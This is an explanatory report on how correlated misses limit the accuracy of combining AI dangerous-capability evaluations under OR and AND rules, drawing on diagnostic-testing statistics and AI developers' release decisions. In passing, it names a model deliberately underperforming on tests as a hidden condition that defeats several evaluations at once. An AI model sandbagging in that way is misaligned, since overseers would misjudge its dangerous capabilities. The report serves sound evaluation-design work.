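# Correlated misses across AI evaluations and the accuracy of combined OR and AND rules

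## What the OR and AND rules are and what they promise

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as helping an amateur make a known virus or breaking into well-defended computers with no person guiding the attack. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. The model attempts a set of tasks, and a person or another program grades the attempts to produce a score. One test rarely covers a whole danger, so developers run several and must combine the results into one decision. The two simplest ways to do this are the OR rule and the AND rule. For each rule, formulas long familiar in medical testing give the accuracy of the combined result from the accuracy of the individual tests.

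### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A score becomes a result only when someone sets a threshold. Anthropic set thresholds for several biology tests in the September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. In two long virology tasks, the model must plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, and a score above 0.80 counts as notable. A multiple-choice virology test with images has a threshold of 0.221, the average score of human experts. In another test, the model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and still get past DNA-synthesis companies' screening, and even "low concern" requires success on all 10 target pathogens.

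A score past the threshold is a positive, which from here on means "judged dangerous". Any other score is a negative. Anthropic uses the milder term "notable capability" for a positive. Reducing scores to positives and negatives loses information, since with a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 give the same result while 0.79 gives the opposite one.

A miss is a negative result on a dangerous system, and a false alarm is a positive result on a safe one. Sensitivity is the probability that a dangerous system tests positive, and specificity is the probability that a safe system tests negative. Lowering the threshold usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and raising it does the reverse. A flawed test can also produce both kinds of error. Anthropic warns, for example, that the automatic grader of its DNA test may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs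 that would never yield a functioning virus.

### The two rules

Under the OR rule, an evaluator judges the system dangerous if at least one test is positive, and under the AND rule, only if every test is positive. In medicine, the OR rule is also called "believe the positive" or the "any" heuristic, and the AND rule "believe the negative" or the "all" heuristic (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*).

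The OR and AND rules are easy to confuse when a policy is stated in terms of clearing a model. Suppose a company promises to release a model only if it tests negative on every evaluation. This is an OR rule for danger, because a single positive is enough to block the release, although the word "every" makes it sound like an AND rule. An AND rule for danger is more lenient, since a single negative is enough to clear the model.

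### What the formulas give

Call the sensitivities of *k* tests s₁ to sₖ and their specificities c₁ to cₖ. If the tests err independently (in a sense explained below), the combined accuracy is as follows.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ) | c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ |
| AND | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ | 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₖ) |

An OR rule (top row) misses a dangerous system only when all *k* tests miss it, and clears a safe system only when all *k* tests come back negative. If the tests' results are independent, the probability of each outcome is the product of the separate tests' probabilities. The same reasoning gives the bottom row, because an AND rule flags a system only when all *k* tests flag it.

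As an example, suppose each test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. These are round numbers, not measurements of any real evaluation.

| Number of tests | OR sensitivity | OR specificity | AND sensitivity | AND specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.903 | 0.64 | 0.9975 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.512 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.774 | 0.328 | above 0.999999 |

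With five tests that each miss one dangerous system in five, the OR rule misses about one in 3,000, but it raises a false alarm on nearly a quarter of safe systems. The AND rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses two out of three dangerous systems.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any testing. If the five-test OR rule clears the model, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the AND rule clears it, the chance falls only to about 7%, which hardly justifies the testing. The OR rule therefore looks very attractive to anyone who fears a miss much more than a false alarm, but this depends on whether it really catches 0.9997 of dangerous models.

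An OR rule flags every system that any one of its tests flags, so its sensitivity is never lower than that of its most sensitive test. Likewise, an AND rule's specificity is never lower than that of its most specific test. These guarantees hold whatever the tests have in common, but the size of the gain, from 0.80 to 0.9997, depends on the tests being independent.

The order of testing doesn't change these figures either, as Böttcher and colleagues show, but it does change the amount of work. An evaluator who applies the OR rule one test at a time can stop at the first positive. With the numbers above and a limit of five tests, a dangerous system needs 1.25 tests on average, while a safe system needs about 4.5. Under an AND rule, the evaluator stops at the first negative. The drawback, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024)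 points out for medicine, is that if the first test is weak, its misses end the process before a better test is run.

### Independent given the truth

The formulas do not require the tests to be independent in the ordinary sense. Two tests that both respond to danger will often agree because they are responding to the same fact, so ordinary independence would be a bad sign.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. When we run two of the tests on all 1,000, each test is positive on 125 models, 80 dangerous and 45 safe. If the two sets of results were unrelated, both tests would be positive on about 16 models. The actual number is about 66, of which 64 are dangerous. All of this extra agreement is harmless because it comes from the tests being good.

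The formulas rely on conditional independence, which means that among dangerous systems, and separately among safe ones, one test's result carries no information about another's. Each test misses 20 of the 100 dangerous models. Under conditional independence, the second test misses one in five of the 20 that the first missed, so 4 models get past both. If the second test instead misses 12 of those 20, each test still has a sensitivity of 0.80, so examining the tests one at a time would not reveal the overlap. But the OR rule now clears 12 dangerous models instead of the 4 the formula predicted. Statisticians correct the formulas for this overlap with one covariance term for the dangerous group and another for the safe group.

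Fanshawe and colleagues call conditional independence a strong assumption. Böttcher and colleagues give two reasons why medical researchers still make it: it keeps the algebra simple, and manufacturers typically publish each test's accuracy but not how its errors correlate with those of other tests. They also give an example where the assumption fails. A PCR test detects the COVID-19 virus, whereas an antibody test detects an immune response that can take weeks to develop, by which time the virus may have gone. Among people who have caught the virus, a positive on one test therefore makes a positive on the other less likely. This dependence helps an OR rule, because each test detects cases the other misses. In their other example, fever and loss of taste may be close to independent signs of some infections. How the errors of different AI evaluations are related has to be measured, because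 it can't be derived from the formulas.

### What sensitivity means for one model

When a doctor says a test has a sensitivity of 0.80, they mean that 80 of every 100 infected people who took it tested positive. That number depends on who was tested as well as on the test. Böttcher and colleagues cite a review of rapid COVID-19 tests in which the lowest sensitivities were 34.3% among patients with symptoms and 28.6% among those without.

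Even with only one new model to test, an evaluator can read sensitivity as a frequency over some class of dangerous systems that would include this model if it were dangerous. Choosing that class is difficult. Earlier models are the obvious candidates, but they were weaker, and the new model is interesting largely because it differs from them.

The other reading treats sensitivity as a degree of belief. The 0.80 is then the evaluator's confidence that this test would come out positive if this model were dangerous. This is probably closer to what people mean when they argue about a particular release. Conditional independence becomes a claim about the evaluator's reasons for doubt. If the evaluator doubts one test because its answer key may be faulty and another because a software tool may be missing, those doubts are separate and it is fair to multiply them. But the evaluator may doubt all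 five tests for the same reason, such as that nobody has found the right way to draw out what the model can do, or that the model is underperforming on purpose. In that case, multiplying the five 0.2s together counts one doubt as if it were five.

Both readings differ from the model's success rate on repeated attempts, which is easy to measure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It would probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But real attacks do not come from that set, and the figure does not measure how often the test would expose a dangerous model.

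Barnett and Thiergart also argue that the two results deserve unequal trust. A success proves that the model can do at least that task. A failure is weak evidence that it cannot, since better tools, more training or another way of asking might turn the failure into a success. If they are right, sensitivity is the quantity evaluators know least about, and it is the one from which the OR rule's 0.9997 is built. (A success is not quite proof of danger, either. The task may be a poor stand-in for the real thing, which is why specificity falls short of 1.)

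### How developers combine results in practice

Developers do not apply either rule mechanically, and Anthropic's biology results from two releases in 2026 show how much room this leaves for judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, used the same four automated tests for its CB-1 threshold as the card for Mythos 5.1, published three months later. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

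| Test | Threshold | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.77, negative | 0.81, positive |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91, positive | 0.87, positive |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 or more | 0.56, positive | 0.58, positive |
| DNA screening evasion | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10, negative | 1 of 10, negative |

Anthropic revised the image test between the two releases, so those two scores are not strictly comparable. For both models, a strict OR rule gives "dangerous" and a strict AND rule gives "safe". Anthropic treated both as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching safeguards. This agrees with the OR rule's result, but Anthropic did not use that rule to decide. In June it described the automated tests as "one indicator among several", alongside expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to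 get dangerous help out of the model) and the model's general strength relative to predecessors for which it had not ruled out CB-1. It would assign CB-1 unless compelling evidence pointed the other way. Even four negative results might not have changed the decision.

Anthropic used judgement to interpret Mythos 5's score of 0.77, which a fixed rule would have counted as a negative. The score was below the threshold, although two earlier, weaker Claude models had scored 0.81 and 0.82 on the same task. Anthropic looked at the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter ones, often leaving out small steps that earn credit under the grading scheme. It concluded that the model still had the ability.

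For the higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic used something close to an AND rule. A model crosses CB-2 if it could stand in for the handful of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. On an RNA design task, Mythos 5.1 beat the first benchmark, which was the 75th percentile of human participants. It also beat the benchmark on a task about predicting which altered viral shells will assemble. An OR rule over those tests gives a positive. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model does not cross CB-2, because its experts found the model weak at generating new ideas, poor at strategic judgement and badly calibrated on technical detail. It regards each of the two automated tests as an early indicator that is necessary but insufficient, so positive results on them could not outweigh the experts' negative judgement. An AND rule misses more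 than an OR rule. How much this matters here depends on how reliable the experts' judgement is, and they did not all agree. Two chemistry reviewers rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero.

Anthropic hedged by restricting access to the model's most advanced biology abilities even though it had ruled CB-2 out. It had done the same in June with Mythos 5, which it placed near the border after an exercise with teams of biologists. Two of the three teams of general biologists, working with the model, outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Under the June procedure, one person, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision on such questions.

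OpenAI's handling of its model Astra looks similar, but the company's definition of danger also contains an "or". *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This differs from an OR rule over test results, because a company could define danger by two alternatives and still require every test for each one to be positive. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the same either-or form.

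OpenAI drew an overall conclusion from benchmarks and expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, but stated no formula for combining the results. In August, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a status that neither rule includes. By the release in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed the model as Critical.

Judgement of this kind can catch what a formula would overlook, as with the short answers on the virology task. But nobody can work out its error rates, because nobody knows which results would have changed the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, calls the process "a function of vibes", though he adds that it mostly yields good decisions. He agrees that the newer model falls short of CB-2 and wants to know what higher number would have put it over. He disagrees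 with the verdict on automated AI research. One of the conditions for that threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and he cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic called this a negative at release but, by thezvi's account, declared the threshold met one day later, based on what it expected from future models.

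## How correlation changes the accuracy of two combined tests

The covariance terms that correct the formulas for independent tests come from a two-by-two table that sorts a group of systems by their results on the two tests.

### The corrected formulas

In the earlier example, two tests each missed 20 of 100 dangerous models, including 12 that both missed. These counts determine every cell of the table. The numbers in brackets are the values expected under conditional independence.

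| | Test 2 positive | Test 2 negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 positive | 72 (64) | 8 (16) | 80 |
| Test 1 negative | 8 (16) | 12 (4) | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Each prediction is off by 8. The error is the same size in every cell because the totals depend only on each test's own sensitivity, so correlation doesn't change them. If 8 more models than predicted fall into the cell where both tests miss, each cell where the tests disagree must have 8 fewer, and the cell where both are positive must have 8 more.

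Dividing the 8 by the 100 models gives the conditional covariance, 0.08, which is the probability that both tests are positive (0.72) minus the product of their separate probabilities (0.64). Let δ (delta) be the covariance among dangerous systems and σ (sigma) the covariance among safe ones. With sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and specificities c₁ and c₂, the probabilities are as follows.

| Results | Dangerous systems | Safe systems |
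|---|---|---|
| Both positive | s₁s₂ + δ | (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) + σ |
| Only test 1 positive | s₁(1 − s₂) − δ | (1 − c₁)c₂ − σ |
| Only test 2 positive | (1 − s₁)s₂ − δ | c₁(1 − c₂) − σ |
| Both negative | (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + δ | c₁c₂ + σ |

The bottom row gives the OR rule's misses and its specificity, and the top row gives the AND rule's sensitivity and its false alarms.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
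|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) − δ | c₁c₂ + σ |
| AND | s₁s₂ + δ | 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) − σ |

In *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017) use the same four formulas for tests on sheep. They call the OR rule "parallel" testing and the AND rule "serial" testing.

A positive δ lowers the OR rule's sensitivity and raises the AND rule's by the same amount, so the two sensitivities always add up to s₁ + s₂. A positive σ raises specificity under the OR rule and lowers it under the AND rule. Positive correlation therefore makes both rules behave more like a single test, which weakens the OR rule's protection against misses and the AND rule's protection against false alarms.

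### Two tests with a sensitivity of 0.80

A covariance of 0.08 is hard to interpret on its own, because its possible size depends on how accurate the tests are. Dividing the covariance δ by √(s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂)) gives the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. When calculated among dangerous systems, it is the miss correlation. In the example, the divisor is 0.16, so the miss correlation is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5.

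The next table shows how the combined accuracy of two tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, changes as the correlation rises. It uses the same correlation in both groups only to save space.

| Correlation | OR sensitivity | AND sensitivity | OR specificity | AND specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.914 | 0.986 |
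| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.926 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

When two tests are equally sensitive, correlated misses reduce the OR sensitivity gained by adding the second test. Compared with the gain under independence, the reduction is a fraction equal to the miss correlation. For example, if each test has a sensitivity of 0.80, adding the second raises OR sensitivity by 0.16, to 0.96, when misses are independent. The gain falls to 0.08 at a miss correlation of 0.5 and to zero at a correlation of 1.

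The drop from 0.96 to 0.88 triples the number of dangerous models that get through. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, a model that two independent tests have cleared has about a 1 in 204 chance of being dangerous. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5 and the false alarms stay independent, the chance rises to about 1 in 69.

A given positive correlation between misses raises the rate at which both tests miss by a larger factor when the tests are more sensitive. Two independent tests with a sensitivity of 0.95 would both miss one dangerous system in 400, but with a miss correlation of 0.5 they would both miss one in 38.

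### How large the covariance can be

No cell of the table can fall below zero, and this limits δ in both directions. As δ rises, the two cells where the tests disagree empty out. The smaller one reaches zero when δ equals min(s₁, s₂) − s₁s₂, where "min" means the smaller of the two. At that point, every dangerous system that the more sensitive test misses gets past the other test too. Putting this value of δ into the formula for OR sensitivity gives

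1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) − min(s₁, s₂) + s₁s₂ = s₁ + s₂ − min(s₁, s₂) = max(s₁, s₂).

This is why OR sensitivity never falls below that of the better test. The same limit applies to σ, with specificities in place of sensitivities.

*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower limit as −(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), at which no dangerous system gets past both tests. This limit applies when the two sensitivities add up to at least 1. If they add up to less than 1, the limit is −s₁s₂, at which no dangerous system is flagged by both tests. An appendix to a finance paper, *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), derives both limits from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, a general result about how closely two variables can move together or apart.

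A negative covariance means that when one test misses a dangerous model, the other is more likely than usual to catch it. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, expect this when tests pick up different subgroups of cases. PCR and antibody tests for COVID-19 are an example. For two tests that each have a sensitivity of 0.80, the lower limit on the covariance δ is −0.04, which is a miss correlation of −0.25. At that limit, each test misses a different 20 of the 100 dangerous models, so the OR rule catches all 100 and the AND rule catches only 60.

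Fanshawe and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two tests always contradict each other, so OR sensitivity is 1 and AND sensitivity is 0. This requires a correlation of −1, and *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) shows that two yes-or-no variables can reach −1 only if their probabilities add up to 1. This is possible for two tests that each have a sensitivity of 0.50, but not for two tests with higher sensitivities.

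Negative covariance can only slightly improve the OR sensitivity of good tests, because they would seldom miss the same system even if their misses were independent. In the example, the best possible pattern of misses would catch 4 more of the 100 dangerous models than independence would, and the worst would catch 16 fewer. An evaluator who assumes independence because the true correlation is unknown is therefore making a fairly optimistic estimate of OR sensitivity, 0.96 in a possible range from 0.80 to 1.

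### Reading a correlation between unequal tests

The phi coefficient can reach 1 only if the two tests are equally sensitive. If one test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the other 0.60, the largest possible δ is 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06, which gives a miss correlation of only 0.41. At this maximum, the weaker test catches nothing the stronger one misses, even though most people would call a correlation of 0.41 moderate.

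*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes for this reason that phi is not a particularly useful measure for yes-or-no events. That seems too strong for tests of similar sensitivity, where phi has the simple meaning given above. For tests of unequal sensitivity, it makes sense to report the largest possible phi alongside the observed one.

Hudak and colleagues use the odds ratio instead, which is the product of the two cells where the tests agree divided by the product of the two cells where they disagree. In the example of 100 dangerous models, this is (72 × 12) / (8 × 8) = 13.5. The odds ratio is 1 when the tests are independent and has no upper limit, whatever the sensitivities. This makes it easier to pool studies in which the tests had different accuracies, although converting an odds ratio back to the OR rule's sensitivity requires solving a quadratic equation.

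Hudak and colleagues apply the method to 11 studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome in a fetus, a short thigh bone and a short upper-arm bone. The odds ratio between the two signs is about 61 among affected fetuses and 22 among unaffected ones. They estimate that counting either sign as a positive result has a sensitivity of 0.407, compared with 0.582 when they force the model to treat the signs as independent. The two signs tend to occur together, so the second measurement finds far fewer extra cases than the product formula predicts.

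### Why the two groups need separate covariances

δ describes how often two tests fail together on dangerous systems, and σ describes how often they raise a false alarm together on safe ones. The algebra does not link the two, and their causes can be quite different. For example, a missing software tool could make two evaluations miss the same dangerous model without making either of them flag a safe one.

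*Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, a manual page for the epidemiology software epiR, gives an example with two tests for infectious salmon anaemia, a viral disease of fish. A PCR test has a sensitivity of 0.926, and an antibody-based test (IFAT) has a sensitivity of 0.784. Both tests missed 9 of 176 infected fish, when about 3 would be expected if the misses were independent. The covariance is 0.035, equivalent to a miss correlation of about 0.33, and it lowers OR sensitivity from the 0.984 expected under independence to 0.949. Among 574 healthy fish, the two tests never raised a false alarm together and the covariance is −0.001, so checking only the healthy fish would not have revealed the correlated misses.

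Thyroid tests show a similar split. Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994), in *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, compared two measurements of the thyroid hormone triiodothyronine, the total amount in the blood and the amount not bound to proteins. The two levels had a correlation of 0.81 among patients with an underactive thyroid but only 0.28 among healthy people. They attribute this to illness worsening or improving over time and moving both measurements with it, whereas healthy people differ from one another in more individual ways.

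| Rule | Sensitivity if independent | Sensitivity observed | Specificity if independent | Specificity observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 92.4% | 82.6% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| AND | 51.6% | 61.7% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The better of the two tests had a sensitivity of 77.6% on its own. Adding the other test under the OR rule raised sensitivity by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 if the tests had been independent. The 0.81 is a correlation between hormone levels, and it weakens when thresholds turn those levels into positive or negative results. The observed sensitivities imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the tests' misses.

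The AND rule's observed false alarm rate was 1.4%, compared with 0.2% under independence. This difference matters a lot when the disease is rare, even though the specificities look almost unaffected and Chiecchio and colleagues suggest that independence may often be a tolerable assumption for healthy people. With 81 healthy people for every patient, a positive result under the AND rule would be right 73.5% of the time if the tests were independent. The observed figure was 35.1%, with a wide margin of error (22.6% to 62.4%). The weak correlation across the whole healthy group was a poor guide here because false alarms come from the few healthy people with extreme hormone levels, and their two measurements agreed more than the overall correlation implied.

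### Tests that measure the same response

The covariance terms go back to a 1985 paper by Vacek, *The effect of conditional dependence on the evaluation of diagnostic tests*. Statisticians could already estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing for certain who was ill, but their method assumed conditional independence. Vacek worked out how the estimates change when that assumption fails. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, built on that table and considered only positive covariances, which they describe as the most common in practice.

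Vacek's paper is also usually cited for the most common explanation of positive covariance, that the tests rely on the same biological mechanism. *Two imperfect tests*, a chapter of an online statistics course, gives the example of two tests for the same antibodies, one in blood and one in milk. An infected cow that has not yet made antibodies will test negative on both, however well the laboratory does its work. Two evaluations that both ask a model to write out a virology plan are probably correlated for a similar reason.

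Gardner, Stryhn and colleagues (2000) examined the size of the effect in practice in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, calculating covariances from published data on toxoplasmosis and brucellosis in pigs and Johne's disease in cattle. The companion paper, *Log-linear and logistic modeling of dependence among diagnostic tests* (2000), reported that the blood tests for these diseases had moderate to high dependence in their sensitivities, and in some cases in their specificities too. It also found that a good combination for Johne's disease needed both available faecal tests but only one of the three blood tests.

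Tests that measure different things can still make correlated errors, though. Mathevon and colleagues tested 1,197 ewes for paratuberculosis (also called Johne's disease) with two antibody tests on blood and a PCR test that looks for the bacterium's DNA in faeces. Nobody knew for certain which ewes were infected, so the researchers compared how well different statistical models fitted the results. In the best-fitting model, only the two antibody tests were dependent among infected ewes, which is consistent with the shared-mechanism explanation. Among uninfected ewes, all three tests were dependent. Using a different method therefore seems to have made the PCR test's misses independent of the antibody tests' misses, but its false alarms were still correlated with theirs.

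### A stool test taken twice

Two tests share a mechanism most closely when they are the same test. Fanshawe and colleagues studied such a case in Oxford, where family doctors order a test for traces of blood in the stool when a patient's symptoms might mean bowel cancer, and some patients took the test twice.

| Results | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 8 | 63 |
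| Only first positive | 1 | 66 |
| Only second positive | 0 | 48 |
| Both negative | 1 | 1,122 |
| Total | 10 | 1,299 |

The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers, a sensitivity of 0.900, and had a specificity of 0.901. If the repeat test were equally accurate and conditionally independent, the OR rule would have a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.811. The OR rule's observed sensitivity was 0.900 (95% confidence interval 0.596 to 0.982) because the repeat missed the same cancer as the first test. Its observed specificity was 0.864 (0.844 to 0.881). The correlation between the two results was 0.667 among patients with cancer and 0.479 among those without cancer.

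The prediction of 0.990 was slightly too high partly because the repeat test found only 8 of the 10 cancers. With that sensitivity, independence predicts 0.98, and the correlation accounts for the rest of the shortfall. The phi of 0.667 is the highest possible for tests with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, which is why the repeat test found no cancers that the first test had missed. It did add 48 false alarms, or about 37 for every 1,000 patients without cancer.

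One cancer missed by both tests is weak evidence that their misses are correlated. The second test missed two of the ten cancers, so even if its misses were unrelated to those of the first, there was a 1 in 5 chance that one of them would be the cancer the first test had missed. Fanshawe and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for cancers missing from the hospital records. They estimated the correlation between the tests among cancer patients at 0.562, with an interval from 0.071 to 0.925, so the tests could be anything from nearly independent to nearly identical in the cancers they miss.

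The evidence from patients without cancer is far stronger. If their false alarms had been independent, about 11 of these patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. The study therefore establishes that false alarms tend to recur in the same patients. The correlation of the misses, which matters more to anyone using an OR rule, remains very uncertain.

### When correlated false alarms help

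The OR rule produces fewer false alarms when the tests' false alarms are positively correlated than when they are independent, and the difference can be large. The epiR manual gives specificities of 0.895, 0.905 and 0.915 for three tests for the bacterium *Brucella suis* in dogs. Multiplying them gives an OR specificity of 0.741, so about 26% of uninfected dogs would get a false alarm. Including the covariances raises the specificity to 0.873 and lowers the false alarm rate to about 13%, not much more than the 10.5% for the least specific test alone.

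A third test makes the formula longer, since there are now three pairs of tests and each has its own covariance. There is also a fourth term for the extent to which all three tests agree beyond what the pairs explain. Wang, Dendukuri and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling conditional dependence among multiple diagnostic tests*, extended Vacek's approach to three or more tests in this way. For uninfected dogs, the calculation starts from the product 0.741, adds each pair's covariance multiplied by the specificity of the remaining test, and subtracts the three-way term:

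0.741 + (0.915 × 0.076) + (0.905 × 0.062) + (0.895 × 0.062) − 0.049 = 0.873.

The tests were more strongly correlated among uninfected dogs than among infected ones, the reverse of the pattern in the fish and the thyroid patients. Converted to phi coefficients, the three correlations among uninfected dogs are between about 0.73 and 0.85. Among infected dogs, the correlation is about 0.63 for one pair of tests but only 0.18 and 0.15 for the other two. Someone who assumed that the correlations in uninfected dogs also held in infected dogs would have badly overestimated how often the tests in each of those two pairs miss the same infection.

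## Why adding more tests stops helping

With five tests, the formulas need 26 correction terms, one for every pair, trio and larger group. Few evaluators will have enough known dangerous models to estimate all 26. It is easier to start from why tests miss together and calculate the overlap from that.

### How a hidden condition correlates misses

Suppose some dangerous models have a property that makes them harder to catch, and the evaluator can't tell which ones have it. It could be an ability that ordinary prompting fails to bring out, or a habit of underperforming on purpose. This report uses the term "hidden condition" for this property, which statisticians would call a missing covariate.

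Suppose 20 of 100 dangerous models have the condition. Each of two tests catches 90% of the models without it but only 40% of the models with it, so each test has an overall sensitivity of 0.80. Within each group, the two tests' misses are independent.

| | Models | Test 1 misses | Test 2 misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | 80 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| With the condition | 20 | 12 | 12 | 7.2 |
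| All dangerous models | 100 | 20 | 20 | 8 |

If misses were independent across all 100 models, we would expect 4 joint misses, but there are 8. Neither test influences the other. The correlation appears only when the two groups are pooled, because a model that test 1 misses probably has the condition. Of the 20 models that test 1 misses, 12 have it, compared with 20 of all 100.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the share of dangerous systems with the condition, a₁ and a₂ the two sensitivities without it, and d₁ and d₂ the amounts by which it lowers them. The probability that both tests are positive is

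(1 − p)a₁a₂ + p(a₁ − d₁)(a₂ − d₂) = a₁a₂ − pa₁d₂ − pa₂d₁ + pd₁d₂.

The overall sensitivities are a₁ − pd₁ and a₂ − pd₂, and their product is

a₁a₂ − pa₁d₂ − pa₂d₁ + p²d₁d₂.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the conditional covariance:

δ = p(1 − p)d₁d₂.

In the example, δ is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04, which gives a miss correlation of 0.25. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) derives the covariance for medical tests from the same product of changes in sensitivity. It also covers hidden conditions that have three values or vary continuously. The largest possible covariance comes from a two-valued condition with a very strong effect on both tests. In the extreme case, both tests catch every dangerous system without the condition and none with it, and the miss correlation is 1.

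Because the two drops are multiplied, a condition that harms only one test creates no covariance. If it lowers one sensitivity and raises the other, the covariance is negative. Halving both drops cuts the covariance to a quarter, so mild conditions create little covariance between two tests. This fits the same medical paper's result that ignoring the dependence usually biases estimates only slightly, even when the condition has a moderate effect.

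A small correlation between misses matters more as the number of tests grows. Suppose the condition lowers each test's sensitivity only from 0.84 to 0.64, so that the average is still 0.80 and the miss correlation is just 0.04. Two tests then both miss 4.6% of dangerous models, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. But five tests all miss about 0.13%, four times the 0.03% expected under independence.

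### Each negative result leaves harder cases behind

For any number of tests, and any number of hidden conditions, the chance that all *k* tests miss is

the average, over hidden conditions, of m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ,

where each *m* is one test's miss rate under that condition. This assumes that the conditions account for all the dependence between the tests. The ordinary OR formula averages each test's miss rate first and then multiplies. When the tests all find the same systems hard, that order gives too small an answer, because the systems with high miss rates dominate the average of the products.

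The next table applies up to five tests, one after another, to the 100 dangerous models from the first example.

| Test | Dangerous models still uncaught | Share of these with the condition | Miss rate on models reaching this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 98% | 55% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 99.7% | 59% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 99.9% | 60% |

The fifth test is as good as the first, but it catches a smaller share of the dangerous models that reach it. The earlier tests have already removed the easy cases, so almost all of the dangerous models left have the condition. Together the five tests miss about one dangerous model in 64, compared with one in 3,125 if their misses were independent. More tests would still help here, since each new one catches 40% of the dangerous models that the earlier tests missed.

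### The shared blind spot

Progress stops altogether if the condition defeats every test outright. Suppose that 15% of dangerous models are in a shared blind spot of this kind and that each test still has an average sensitivity of 0.80. The tests must then catch 0.80/0.85 = 94.1% of the other dangerous models, missing 5.88% of them. The chance that all *k* tests miss is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0588ᵏ.

The second term shrinks very fast and the first never changes.

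| Number of tests | OR sensitivity if independent | OR sensitivity with blind spot | AND sensitivity if independent | AND sensitivity with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.847 | 0.64 | 0.753 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.8498 | 0.512 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.8500 | 0.328 | 0.628 |

The second test brings OR sensitivity almost to its ceiling of 0.85, and the other three add practically nothing.

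If average sensitivity stays at 0.80, concentrating the misses on 15% of the dangerous models raises AND sensitivity from 0.328 to 0.628, because the tests agree far more often on the rest. The AND rule still misses more dangerous models than the OR rule, 37% against 15%.

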